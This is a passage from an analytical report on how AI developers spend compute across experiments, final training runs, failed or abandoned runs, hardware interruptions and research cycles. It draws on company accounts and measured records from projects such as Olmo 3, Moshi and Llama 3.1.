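The forecast can go wrong because it extrapolates so far beyond the data. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, and the final run uses a thousand times as much compute as the largest experiment. If the true exponent is 10% smaller than the fitted one, the finished model will only reach the loss the developer expected from half as much compute. Small, noisy runs can easily produce an error of that size. The obvious protection is a rehearsal at a tenth or a hundredth of full size, but this takes a lot of compute, which is one reason experiment budgets grow along with final runs.

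A comparison between two training recipes can also come out differently at full size. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* reports that the returns from a second stage of training flatten if the first stage was very long, so a test on a briefly trained model would lead developers to overestimate the gains for a heavily trained one.

Even an accurate forecast of the loss omits much of what a developer wants to know. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares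 Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test settings varied between models, so the exact gaps mean little, but the settings alone probably don't explain why o3 scored 12 points higher despite its worse loss. Developers therefore have to test post-training on models that are already strong, because they can't predict its effects from curves fitted to pretraining runs.

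### The accounts of three companies

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their R&D compute spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with an estimate of what the companies' released models cost to train, and added an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
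|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The total spending comes from the companies, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. For most models, Denain and Wu started from the training compute in Epoch AI's database and converted it into dollars:

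**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

The first part of the formula gives the number of chip-hours, with 3,600 converting seconds to hours. For the two Chinese companies, the estimate assumes H800 chips, an MFU of 15 to 35 percent in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Companies pay for training some months before a model comes out, so the comparison matches each spending period with a release period that starts and ends one quarter later.

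These assumptions leave a lot of room for error. A run the size of GPT-4's would cost $25 million at the cheap end of both ranges and $118 million at the expensive end. To test the effect of this uncertainty, Denain and Wu drew the uncertain values at random 50,000 times, using the same utilization and price for all models in each draw. This is the cautious choice because an unusually high price would probably apply to every model, so the errors would not cancel out.

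The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. This stage uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, but the article gives two different ranges for its model FLOP utilization (MFU), 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. Using the lower range would roughly triple the stage's estimated cost.

The share of MiniMax's research compute that went to final runs depends heavily on its Hailuo video generator. The company did not disclose enough to determine the training compute of Hailuo 02, and the estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls from 22.6 to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure is too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but leaves its experiments in the denominator.

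Denain and Wu give no range for Z.ai. If its estimate has about the same proportional error as MiniMax's without Hailuo, its true share could be anywhere from 6 to 24 percent. The ranking of the three companies is therefore uncertain, and MiniMax's higher figure isn't good evidence that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments. Z.ai also disclosed what it paid outside firms for computing but not what it spent on its own hardware, so the figure for its total R&D spending is probably too low and the share for final runs too high.

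The OpenAI figure is based on documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024 and that journalists later reported. They listed $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI incurred $2 billion in research compute costs in 2024, for a total of $5 billion. The share for final runs stays close to a tenth under other assumptions. It would be 12 percent of a $4 billion total if the research cost was not spread, and 8 percent of a $6 billion total if it was spread over three years.

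Most of the $480 million that OpenAI spent on final runs probably went into GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that the model's training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which would cost about $390 million at the middle of those ranges. This estimate is less certain than the accounting. Even if the final runs had cost twice as much as estimated, four-fifths of OpenAI's R&D compute spending would still have gone elsewhere.

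All these figures are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP, because chips do less work per hour during experiments, when they sit idle between runs and while researchers look for bugs. If experiments used the chips half as efficiently, final runs would account for about 18 percent of the FLOP at OpenAI, 22 percent at Z.ai and 37 percent at MiniMax. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) wrongly states that counting FLOP would make the gap between experiments and final runs larger.

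Spending is the better measure for working out how many models a stock of chips can train. A rented chip costs the same whether it is calculating or idle, and final runs cannot use the hours it sits idle between experiments.

### The measured record of Olmo 3

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has a log of chip-hours, which the company accounts lack. The models come in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each with a version that follows instructions and a version that reasons at length before it answers. The project took 8.34 million hours on H100 chips, not counting data generation. Morrison and colleagues (2026) found that 82.2 percent of those hours went to development, meaning experiments and failed runs.

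| Stage | Total chip-hours | Final runs | Share for development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimization | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 503,000 | 36,000 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | 910,000 | 80,000 | 91.3% |
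| All stages | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% |

Mid-training continues pretraining on a smaller amount of carefully chosen text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers, and preference optimization trains it on pairs of answers where one is better.

Development takes the smallest share of compute in pretraining because a million-hour final run is too large to repeat many times at full length. Olmo 3's pretraining experiments used only about twice as many hours as the final runs. Later stages are short enough for developers to repeat in full, and developing Olmo 3's mid-training took 39 times as many hours as the final mid-training runs.

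Longer pipelines tend to raise the share of compute used for experiments, because each new stage has its own settings and needs its own round of trials, while its final run adds little to the total. Morrison and colleagues count at least six such rounds for Olmo 3, compared with one for a model that is only pretrained. They attribute the increase in this share since the institute's earlier models directly to the added stages.

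By their own numbers, the stages after mid-training seem to have been a minor cause, since they took only a fifth of the chip-hours. Without them, the share for development would have been 79.5 percent, less than three points lower. The earlier models also had mid-training recipes to test, so the larger cause seems to be that the institute ran far more experiments on pretraining and data for each model it finished. Post-training may matter more for companies that now put much more compute into reinforcement learning than the institute did for Olmo 3.

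Reinforcement learning also wastes chip time in a way that pretraining does not. One group of chips generates answers to problems, and a second group uses the scored answers to update the model. Answers from the reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about eight times as long as the update that followed. The second group therefore sat idle about 75 percent of the time. The institute had already let the two groups work without waiting for each other at every step, and assigning more chips to generation would have helped only partly, because a few very long answers can delay everything behind them. If the chips were idle just as often during experiments, idling wasted about 380,000 chip-hours over the whole project, a quarter of the total used by all the final runs.

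The 8.34 million hours don't include generating the synthetic data. Hours on different chips are hard to add up, but by Morrison and colleagues' estimates, generating the data emitted slightly more carbon than all the final runs together. Counting it as development would raise development's share to 84 percent.

### Earlier open models

Measurements from older projects vary more widely, partly because each team measured something different.

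| Project | What was measured | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (2022) | Carbon emissions | about 50% | about 50% |
| BLOOM (2022) | Carbon emissions | 37% | 63% |
| Earlier Olmo models | Energy | 67% | 33% |
| Earlier Olmo models | Chip-hours | 59% | 41% |
| Olmo 3 | Chip-hours | 18% | 82% |

For the earlier Olmo models, Morrison and colleagues (2025) wrote that development had about 50 percent of the impact of final training, meaning 459 megawatt-hours on top of 913, or a third of the total. The 2026 paper misquoted this as half of all compute, which makes the rise to 82 percent look smaller than it was. However, the 913 megawatt-hours include about 84 for models the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those as development would raise its share of the energy from 33 to 40 percent.

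The final training run of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, produced about 37 percent of the project's computing emissions, according to *BLOOM* (2022). The other 63 percent came from intermediate training runs, evaluation and other work. The same paper cites an estimate from the developers of Meta's OPT that experiments, baselines and ablations roughly doubled that model's footprint. Both models were built before long post-training pipelines became normal, so experiments taking a large share of compute is not new, and that share does not rise steadily each year.

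The split between experiments and final runs also depends on how unfamiliar the task is. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) found in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* that final training took less than 4 percent of the compute for Moshi, a new kind of speech model.

### From small open projects to the largest companies

Morrison and colleagues point out that their 82 percent falls within the range of 77 to 90 percent implied by the accounts of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because the figures cover different work. The Olmo figure covers one family of text models and leaves out data generation, while the company figures cover all use of a firm's research chips, including basic research and work on products that are never released.

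Olmo 3 was also trained at a much smaller scale than the largest models. Its biggest pretraining run took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1/400 of Grok 4's training. Experiments the size of Olmo's would be negligible next to a final run at one of the largest companies, but OpenAI's accounts show that its experiments in 2024 were larger than that. Olmo is most useful for showing how computing time is divided among stages such as mid-training and reinforcement learning, which stock exchange filings don't separate. It is a poor guide to the exact share of compute that goes to experiments at a company with a thousand times the budget.

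More direct evidence about the largest companies is scarce, although Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider the distribution of compute one of the easier things for companies to track. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures for one week in July in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6 percent of the company's AI R&D compute that week and research driven by AI about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These categories don't separate experiments from final runs, so they don't help much here.

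Anthropic's spending allows a rough check. Radar Digital, citing Kaplan's article, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter replied that the company's largest models may have taken more. At 35 percent utilization and $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million. At 15 percent utilization, which may be more realistic if reinforcement learning makes up much of the run, it costs about $370 million.

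Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If half of this went to R&D and the company finished ten models of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, final runs would take between 8 and 19 percent of its R&D compute spending. Both assumptions are guesses, and a single much larger model could push the share well above that range. But even at the higher cost per model used for that range, Anthropic would have to finish about 27 models of 10²⁶ FLOP a year for final runs to take half of its R&D compute spending.

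## What failed and abandoned runs cost

Some of the compute developers put into experiments and final runs produces nothing they can use. A run may start with a bug or a bad setting, training may become unstable, a broken chip may wipe out hours of work, or a company may decide not to release a large model it has finished. Bugs and broken chips each seem to waste about a tenth or less of a well-run project's compute, far too little to explain why countries train so few models.

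### Bugs and bad settings

The most detailed record of failed runs comes from the speech model Moshi. Kyutai, a privately funded laboratory in Paris, built Moshi over nine months and gave López-Rauhut and colleagues the logs of 3,534 training runs. The whole project used about 3.3 million hours of H100 chip time, or 372 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip running for a year).

| Use | Share of Moshi's compute |
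|---|---|
| Design and tuning | 71% |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 3.9% |
| Final runs | under 4% |

A run counted as failed if its result was too poor to use even for choosing settings. Kyutai had 1,472 failed runs, or 42 percent of the logged runs. They took only a tenth of the compute because the researchers stopped most of them quickly. The average failed run used about 220 chip-hours, a little over a day on a machine with eight chips, and only four took more than a chip-year. The 80 ablation runs averaged roughly 4,500 chip-hours, and 13 took more than a chip-year.

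Debugging and failure together took almost 14 percent of the project's compute, but the true figure is probably slightly higher. Kyutai supplied only totals for the text model inside Moshi, which took 14 percent of the compute, so any failed runs there are presumably counted under design and tuning. Debugging and failure account for about 16 percent of the compute used for everything else.

Thirteen percent of the logged runs used 89 percent of the chip-hours, and the 19 largest alone used 30 percent. López-Rauhut and colleagues therefore advise researchers to closely watch any run that uses more than a chip-month. This is sensible because a mistake in one of the 19 largest runs could have wasted as many chip-hours as a hundred or more ordinary failures.

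Bugs also interrupt large runs already under way. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one month of failures in jobs on more than 2,000 chips. Of 62 crashes in which a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to, 41 came from the engineers' own code and 21 from the hardware or system software. Engineers resolved 7 percent of all incidents in one of the company's big pretraining jobs, and 11 percent in another, by going back to an earlier version of the code.

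### Why the speech model needed so many more experiments

Developing Moshi's text model took 6.5 times as much compute as its final training run. For the main speech model, the ratio was about 40. Developers of text models can draw on years of published work, and scaling laws let them test ideas on small models first. Kyutai, which built Moshi, had much less of either for a model that takes in speech and produces speech directly, so it had to do more of its testing at large scale. It also spent a quarter of the project's compute exploring different designs early on, a phase that had no final run.

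Another part of Moshi supports this explanation. Kyutai modified the main model to make a generator of spoken conversations for training data. By then the researchers had solved most of the problems. The final run took 10.6 percent of the compute for the generator's post-training, compared with 0.9 percent for the same stage of the main model.

Kyutai was also a new laboratory, so Moshi's total includes groundwork that an older company would have counted under earlier projects. The text model's final run took 15.5 percent of its total compute, within the range of 10 to 23 percent at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. The text model is therefore a better guide than the speech model to how much compute ordinary language models take.

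### Unstable runs

Training can go wrong even when the code has no bugs. An unusual batch of text or a numerical error can change the parameters too much in one step, making the model's loss jump. In bad cases the calculations produce invalid values, called NaN (not a number). Developers usually go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, then skip the troublesome batch or change the settings. They lose the work done since that copy and the time spent finding the cause.

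Experienced developers seem to lose little to training instability. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta saw few jumps in the loss while pretraining Llama 3.1's largest model, and never had to intervene to stop it from diverging. The Chinese company Meituan said it never had to go back to an earlier copy of LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Cunningham (2026) in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. However, both companies were describing their successes, and a run that collapsed and never led to a product would probably not appear in any paper.

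In ByteDance's broader records, Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. Only 148 involved NaN values, but these took 71 minutes on average to resolve, while the most common kind of crash took a minute and a half.

Some instability comes from chips that miscalculate without reporting an error, a fault known as silent data corruption. In a Meta job on about 32,000 chips, engineers traced 37 interruptions of this general kind to seven servers, and finding each cause took several hours to several days. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in which 32 neighboring parameters, out of 2 trillion, jumped by more than ten million. Because the chips combine their results at every step, one faulty server can corrupt the whole model.

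### Hardware faults

Usually, every chip has to finish a training step before any can start the next. If one breaks, they all stop and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model with a record of its place in the training data.

The best-known record of training interruptions covers 54 days of Llama 3.1's pretraining on 16,384 H100s. Meta had 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned, and attributed about 78 percent of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware trouble. The chips still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

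Later papers often misquote the failure rate. Wan and colleagues cite a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, and *TrainMover* (2024) gives a mean time to failure of 2.7 hours, but both figures count all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance. Unexpected interruptions came every 3.1 hours on average, and those caused by hardware came about every four hours.

Interruptions become more frequent in proportion to the number of chips (*SPARe*, 2026), so the fairest way to compare jobs is by chip-hours per interruption. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives figures for Meta's older OPT model, and Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives them for Solar Open, a South Korean model.

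| Job | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (2022) | 992 | about 8 hours | 8,000 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Solar Open (2025) | 480 | 56 hours | 27,000 |
| Meta's 32,000-chip job | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

Not all developers define an interruption the same way, but reliability has clearly improved since OPT. Solar Open's training was less reliable than Llama 3.1's, perhaps because it ran on Nvidia's B200 soon after the chip came out, when software support was still poor. Useful training took up 95 to 97 percent of the time in Meta's job on 32,000 chips and up to 97 percent in ByteDance's three-month job on 9,600 chips.

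Larger clusters may be much harder to keep running. Salpekar and colleagues expect a cluster of 100,000 chips to have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting takes about 10 minutes at that size, partly because the chips need 200 seconds to reconnect, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 chips. That would leave 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44 percent.

The 44 percent estimate may be too pessimistic. At the failure rate of Meta's own 32,000-chip job, a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail every 50 minutes, not every 18, and would spend 80 percent of its time training. The paper does not explain why the larger cluster would have nearly three times as many failures per chip. Lablup cites another estimate, of one failure every 30 minutes, which would leave 67 percent of the time for training. But all three percentages would be lower if they accounted for the time the chips would spend repeating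 work done since the last checkpoint.

Meta's solution is to divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip breaks, only its group restarts, and the others continue with slightly less data per step. The returning group copies the current model from a working group and contributes nothing for one step, after which all the groups match again. In a test with 98,000 chips, this cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3, which would raise useful time from 44 to 80 percent. Meta tested the effect on model quality with only 256 chips, so that result is less certain.

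Slow chips may waste more computing time than broken ones. Lablup cites a study of production clusters in which waiting for chips that fell behind wasted 10.4 percent of all chip-hours. Uneven workloads and pauses while software cleared out memory caused these delays more often than faulty hardware did.

Subtracting most of these losses from the theoretical capacity would probably count them twice, because the 35 percent utilization used to calculate that capacity is based on total chip-hours, which include time lost to faults and slow chips. Clusters of Chinese chips may be an exception. Cunningham assumes that they make progress only 40 to 75 percent of the time, but this is a guess, because Meituan has not disclosed how long LongCat's training took or how often its chips failed.

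### How often to save progress

Saving a checkpoint briefly stops training, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If S is the time it takes to save, T the time between checkpoints and M the average time between failures, the share of time lost is approximately

**S ÷ T + T ÷ 2M**

A training run loses time saving checkpoints and, after a failure, repeating the work done since the last one. The repeated work averages half the interval between checkpoints, because a failure comes on average halfway through it. The total time lost is lowest when the interval, T, is the square root of 2 × S × M, where S is the time it takes to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. This result is known as the Young/Daly formula.

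For most of Solar Open's training, saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds and failures occurred every 56.2 hours on average. The developers saved every 133.5 minutes, but Lablup calculated that saving every 45 minutes would have been best.

| Time between checkpoints | Time spent saving | Work repeated | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 45 minutes | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
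| 133.5 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 8 hours | 0.1% | 7.1% | 7.2% |

Choosing the best interval would have saved the developers less than one percent of their time. They lost more time getting the job running again. Each failure led to an average of 0.98 hours of repeated work, but the median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job automatically and 3.3 hours when people did it. Loading the model and data alone took about half an hour.

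Checkpoints matter more in a large cluster because failures are more frequent. With the same 18-second save and a failure every 3.1 hours, as in Llama 3.1's training, the best interval between checkpoints is 11 minutes, and 5.7 percent of computing time is lost. With a failure every 18 minutes, the best interval is a little over 3 minutes and the loss is 18 percent, not counting time spent restarting.

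Faster saving removes most of this loss. ByteDance's system copies the model into ordinary memory while training continues and keeps backups on other machines. Each save stops the chips for no more than 0.04 seconds, so the system can save after every step while slowing training by less than 1 percent. Once saving takes so little time, developers have more to gain from faster restarts than from even faster saves.

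### Models abandoned after training

A finished model that a company never releases is, at least in theory, the largest single waste of compute. Nobody knows how often this happens, because companies have little reason to announce it, and most known cases come from leaks.

The clearest case is Llama 4 Behemoth. In April 2025, Meta announced that it was pretraining the model on 32,000 chips, each sustaining 3.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Willison's *Llama 4* quotes a post by Meta's head of generative AI, who said that Behemoth was still training and already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests.

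Later events are known mainly from press reports. In May, Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the release had slipped from June to the fall or later. In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal test results. Testing stopped when Meta set up its Superintelligence Lab, according to Analytics India Magazine's summary of that report. Meta had never promised a release date, and its spokesperson said only that the company had not released everything it had developed, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness — that may be changing*.

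Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters for each token, and Lockwood's *Llama 4* puts the model's training data at more than 30 trillion tokens. Pretraining therefore took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times as much as GPT-4. At the speed Meta reported, this is 37 million chip-hours, or 48 days on 32,000 chips, and would cost about $74 million at $2 per chip-hour. All the chips Meta owned at the end of 2025 could have supplied that many chip-hours in 16 hours.

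Meta did get some value from its spending on Behemoth. It trained the two smaller Llama 4 models it released to imitate Behemoth's predictions, as Capacity Media's *Meet Meta's Llama 4* explains. But those models came out while Behemoth was still training, so they gained nothing from the later part of the run.

DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei chips, often mentioned alongside Behemoth, was a failed attempt at training rather than a finished model that the company dropped. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing three sources, reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips for its planned R2 model. The company could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) reports that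 DeepSeek then trained on Nvidia chips and kept Huawei's for inference.

DeepSeek has since said that it optimized V4, which it previewed in April 2026, for Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that it used those chips for some of the training. Neither claim shows that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on them, and Cunningham thinks it still keeps its Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

No public figure exists for how much compute DeepSeek lost, but the amount was probably small by national standards and probably mattered less than the delay to the model. Ten attempts that each used as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's entire training would add up to about 0.1 percent of what China's chips could theoretically do in a year.

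A postponed model also differs from an abandoned one. In March 2026, Meta delayed the release of a model code-named Avocado because it lagged behind Google's Gemini 3.0 in internal tests, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns*. A company that delays a model to improve it can usually keep the pretrained version and use more compute on post-training, so most of the original run is not lost.

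### Whether a failed experiment is a waste

An experiment that finds no improvement can still be worth running. Suppose that a test takes 1 percent of the compute of the final run and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a change that reduces the final run's compute by 20 percent. Ten such tests take 10 percent of the final run's compute and save 20 percent on average, even though about nine of them fail. The developer can't skip the failures because it doesn't know beforehand which tests will fail.

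Developers learn nothing about how to build a better model from a run that fails because someone typed the wrong setting. The Moshi study separates such errors fairly well from failures that developers can learn from. It counts designs that Kyutai tried and rejected as part of design and tuning, and puts unusable runs in their own category. Some of those unusable runs tested designs that turned out to be hopeless, which is useful to know, so avoidable errors probably took less than 10 percent of Moshi's compute.

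If Kyutai could have prevented every failed run, it could have done about 11 percent more work with the same chips. If there had also been no bugs, and so no need for debugging, the gain would have been 16 percent. Developers debug with small runs to keep mistakes out of large ones. For a large final run, preventing all interruptions would add about 3 percent if the chips already spent 97 percent of their time training, and about 11 percent if they spent 90 percent.

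Removing the informative failures would save far more, but no developer could do it. If Kyutai had known the right design from the start, it would have needed only the final runs and could have made about 25 models like Moshi with the same compute. Better forecasts from small experiments could realistically achieve part of this saving, and would probably save more than preventing bugs. The ablations are easier to cut. Kyutai ran most of them after training the final model, to support the claims in its paper, and López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest that smaller models or shorter runs would often have been enough.

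Some errors are hard to avoid because they appear only at full scale. Solar Open's developers saw no storage bottleneck in tests with two to four machines but ran into one with 60. Meta catches some of these errors early by simulating large jobs on ordinary processors, which are much more plentiful than AI chips. In simulation, one coordination step took 9 seconds with 100,000 chips, and engineers cut it to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready.

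Stopping a healthy run can be worth the lost time. About 17 percent of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted were deliberate stops, mostly to install faster code or try new settings. In two large jobs, such changes raised MFU to 1.25 and 1.58 times its starting level, while the time lost to all interruptions stayed at around 3 percent for most of the training.

Behemoth falls somewhere between an informative failure and an avoidable one. Meta learned that its recipe did not work well enough at that size, but it might have learned this from a trial run with a tenth of the compute. Other companies may have learned little, because Meta never published what went wrong. Such secrecy could waste more of a country's compute than bugs do, since several companies may each use compute to discover that the same idea fails, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

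## How research cycles limit the number of training runs

Even a project in which nothing fails takes many months, because a developer cannot settle most questions about a large model until earlier tests have finished. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for the pretraining loss of its base models, which are models that have been through pretraining but not post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, counts 13 of these models since GPT-3.5 in 2022, or about three a year. The list may be incomplete, but even several times as many models would be far fewer than the 900 or so GPT-4-sized runs that the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could in theory complete in a year.

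### From idea to release

GPT-4.5's timetable is unusually well documented for a large model because some of the people who built it discussed the work in a video OpenAI published in April 2025. According to the notes and quotations in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, the project began about two years earlier, when OpenAI knew a big new cluster was coming.

A project like this starts with ideas and small tests. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, describes its standard small test in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). It trains a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which takes eight H100s about a day and a half. The company drops any change that makes the small model worse. It tests helpful changes for longer, or on a model closer to the final size, before relying on them.

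OpenAI spent about a year on planning and tests before it started GPT-4.5's final run. The tests included several very large trial runs, according to quotations in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. For the last six to nine months of that year, the researchers designing the model worked closely with the engineers building the training system, so that the model would suit the cluster.

Developers eventually have to settle on a training recipe and start the run. OpenAI's staff said they almost always start a large run with many problems unsolved, because solving them all first would delay it too long. They kept improving the code during the GPT-4.5 run, and some changes helped more than they had expected. Early on, the estimated time to finish training on the team's status tracker was about two years, but it fell as engineers fixed problems. One bug caused several faults that had looked unrelated, though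 it had received the fewest votes when the team voted on likely causes.

Epoch AI estimates that the training run for GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days. OpenAI released the model on February 27, 2025, two years after GPT-4 (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*). If the project began in spring 2023 and the run began a year later, that leaves about five to seven months for post-training, safety testing and any delays. The dates are rough, so this figure could easily be off by a few months.

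Smaller projects are much faster. Hugging Face planned about three months for SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model. It spent 15 days on pretraining tests, 10 on mid-training tests, 30 on the main run, and 7 on a restart and debugging. (The playbook also mentions 20 days of pretraining tests, but its chip-hours match 15.) The 30 days include downtime, and Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* gives 24 days for the training alone, on 384 H100s.

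The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation. Pretraining, including mid-training, took about 47 of those days and post-training took 9, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). The post-training time included repeated attempts at each stage with different settings. The Allen Institute then continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

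Safety testing is the hardest stage to quantify. Developers can begin it on unfinished versions, but the last checks require the finished model. The release can take only days. In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations first and planned to extend access to paying subscribers and business customers over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Work that can overlap and work that has to wait

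A developer can test independent questions at the same time. If Hugging Face ran 100 of its standard small tests one after another on eight chips, they would take five months. With 192 chips it could run 24 at once and finish in about a week.

But many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Hugging Face advises developers to change one thing at a time, add each successful change to the recipe, and test the next change against the improved version. Ten such tests in a row take 15 days, and extra chips shorten that only if the company spreads each test over more of them. It could test all ten changes in parallel, each against the original recipe, but changes that help separately may interfere with each other, so it would still have to test the combination.

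Other steps have a fixed order too. Each larger trial depends on the results of smaller ones, and full post-training needs a pretrained model. Training is also sequential within a single run, because each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced. More chips can process more examples per step, but only up to a point. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1 to keep improving the model over many thousands of steps. The extra 21 days of training for Olmo 3.1 used only 224 chips. The 1,024 chips that the institute used for most of pretraining could provide the same chip-hours in less than five days, but long answers would probably keep the work from dividing that well across them.

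Doubling the number of chips shortens the research cycle by less than half, because more chips speed up only part of the work. Suppose a model takes 12 months, and 6 of those go to computing that speeds up in proportion to the number of chips. The other 6 go to writing code, collecting data, studying results and running steps that more chips cannot speed up. Twice as many chips would shorten the cycle to 9 months, and no number of chips could bring it below 6.

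Developers have mostly used extra chips to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Yet Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

Projects can overlap, however, so a two-year cycle does not mean one model every two years. The relation is

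**models per year = projects under way ÷ years per project**

If each of OpenAI's base models took one to two years, finishing three a year would require three to six projects at once. Those projects can share much of their research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud as the product of two years of research. gw estimates that Spud dates from around March 2026 and that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, followed only five or six months later. The later model therefore can't have waited for another two years of research.

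Chips are often busy throughout the research cycle. While one model is in its final training run, the developer can use other chips to test post-training methods or prepare the next model. Hugging Face, for example, ran some of its SmolLM3 tests during the main run. Research therefore mainly changes how the chips are used. The theoretical capacity counts each chip-hour toward training another GPT-4, but a developer may use that hour for one of many tests of a data mixture.

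A country could avoid most of the research by reusing the same training recipe. OpenAI's staff said that GPT-4 had become much easier to retrain by the time they built GPT-4.5. But a second copy of a model is worth almost nothing, since the first can run on as many chips as its owner likes.

### Why developers do not start early and train for years

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why a developer with a good training recipe would be mistaken to start its next final run at once and let it continue for years. Chips get faster for the same price, and better algorithms get more out of each operation, so a run that starts later can overtake one that started earlier.

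Suppose that a model has to be finished by date T, and the developer chooses a starting date S. Effective compute is compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so a method that needs half as many operations for the same result counts as a doubling. If the effective compute that a given budget provides per unit of time grows at a rate g, the total by the deadline is

**C = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)**

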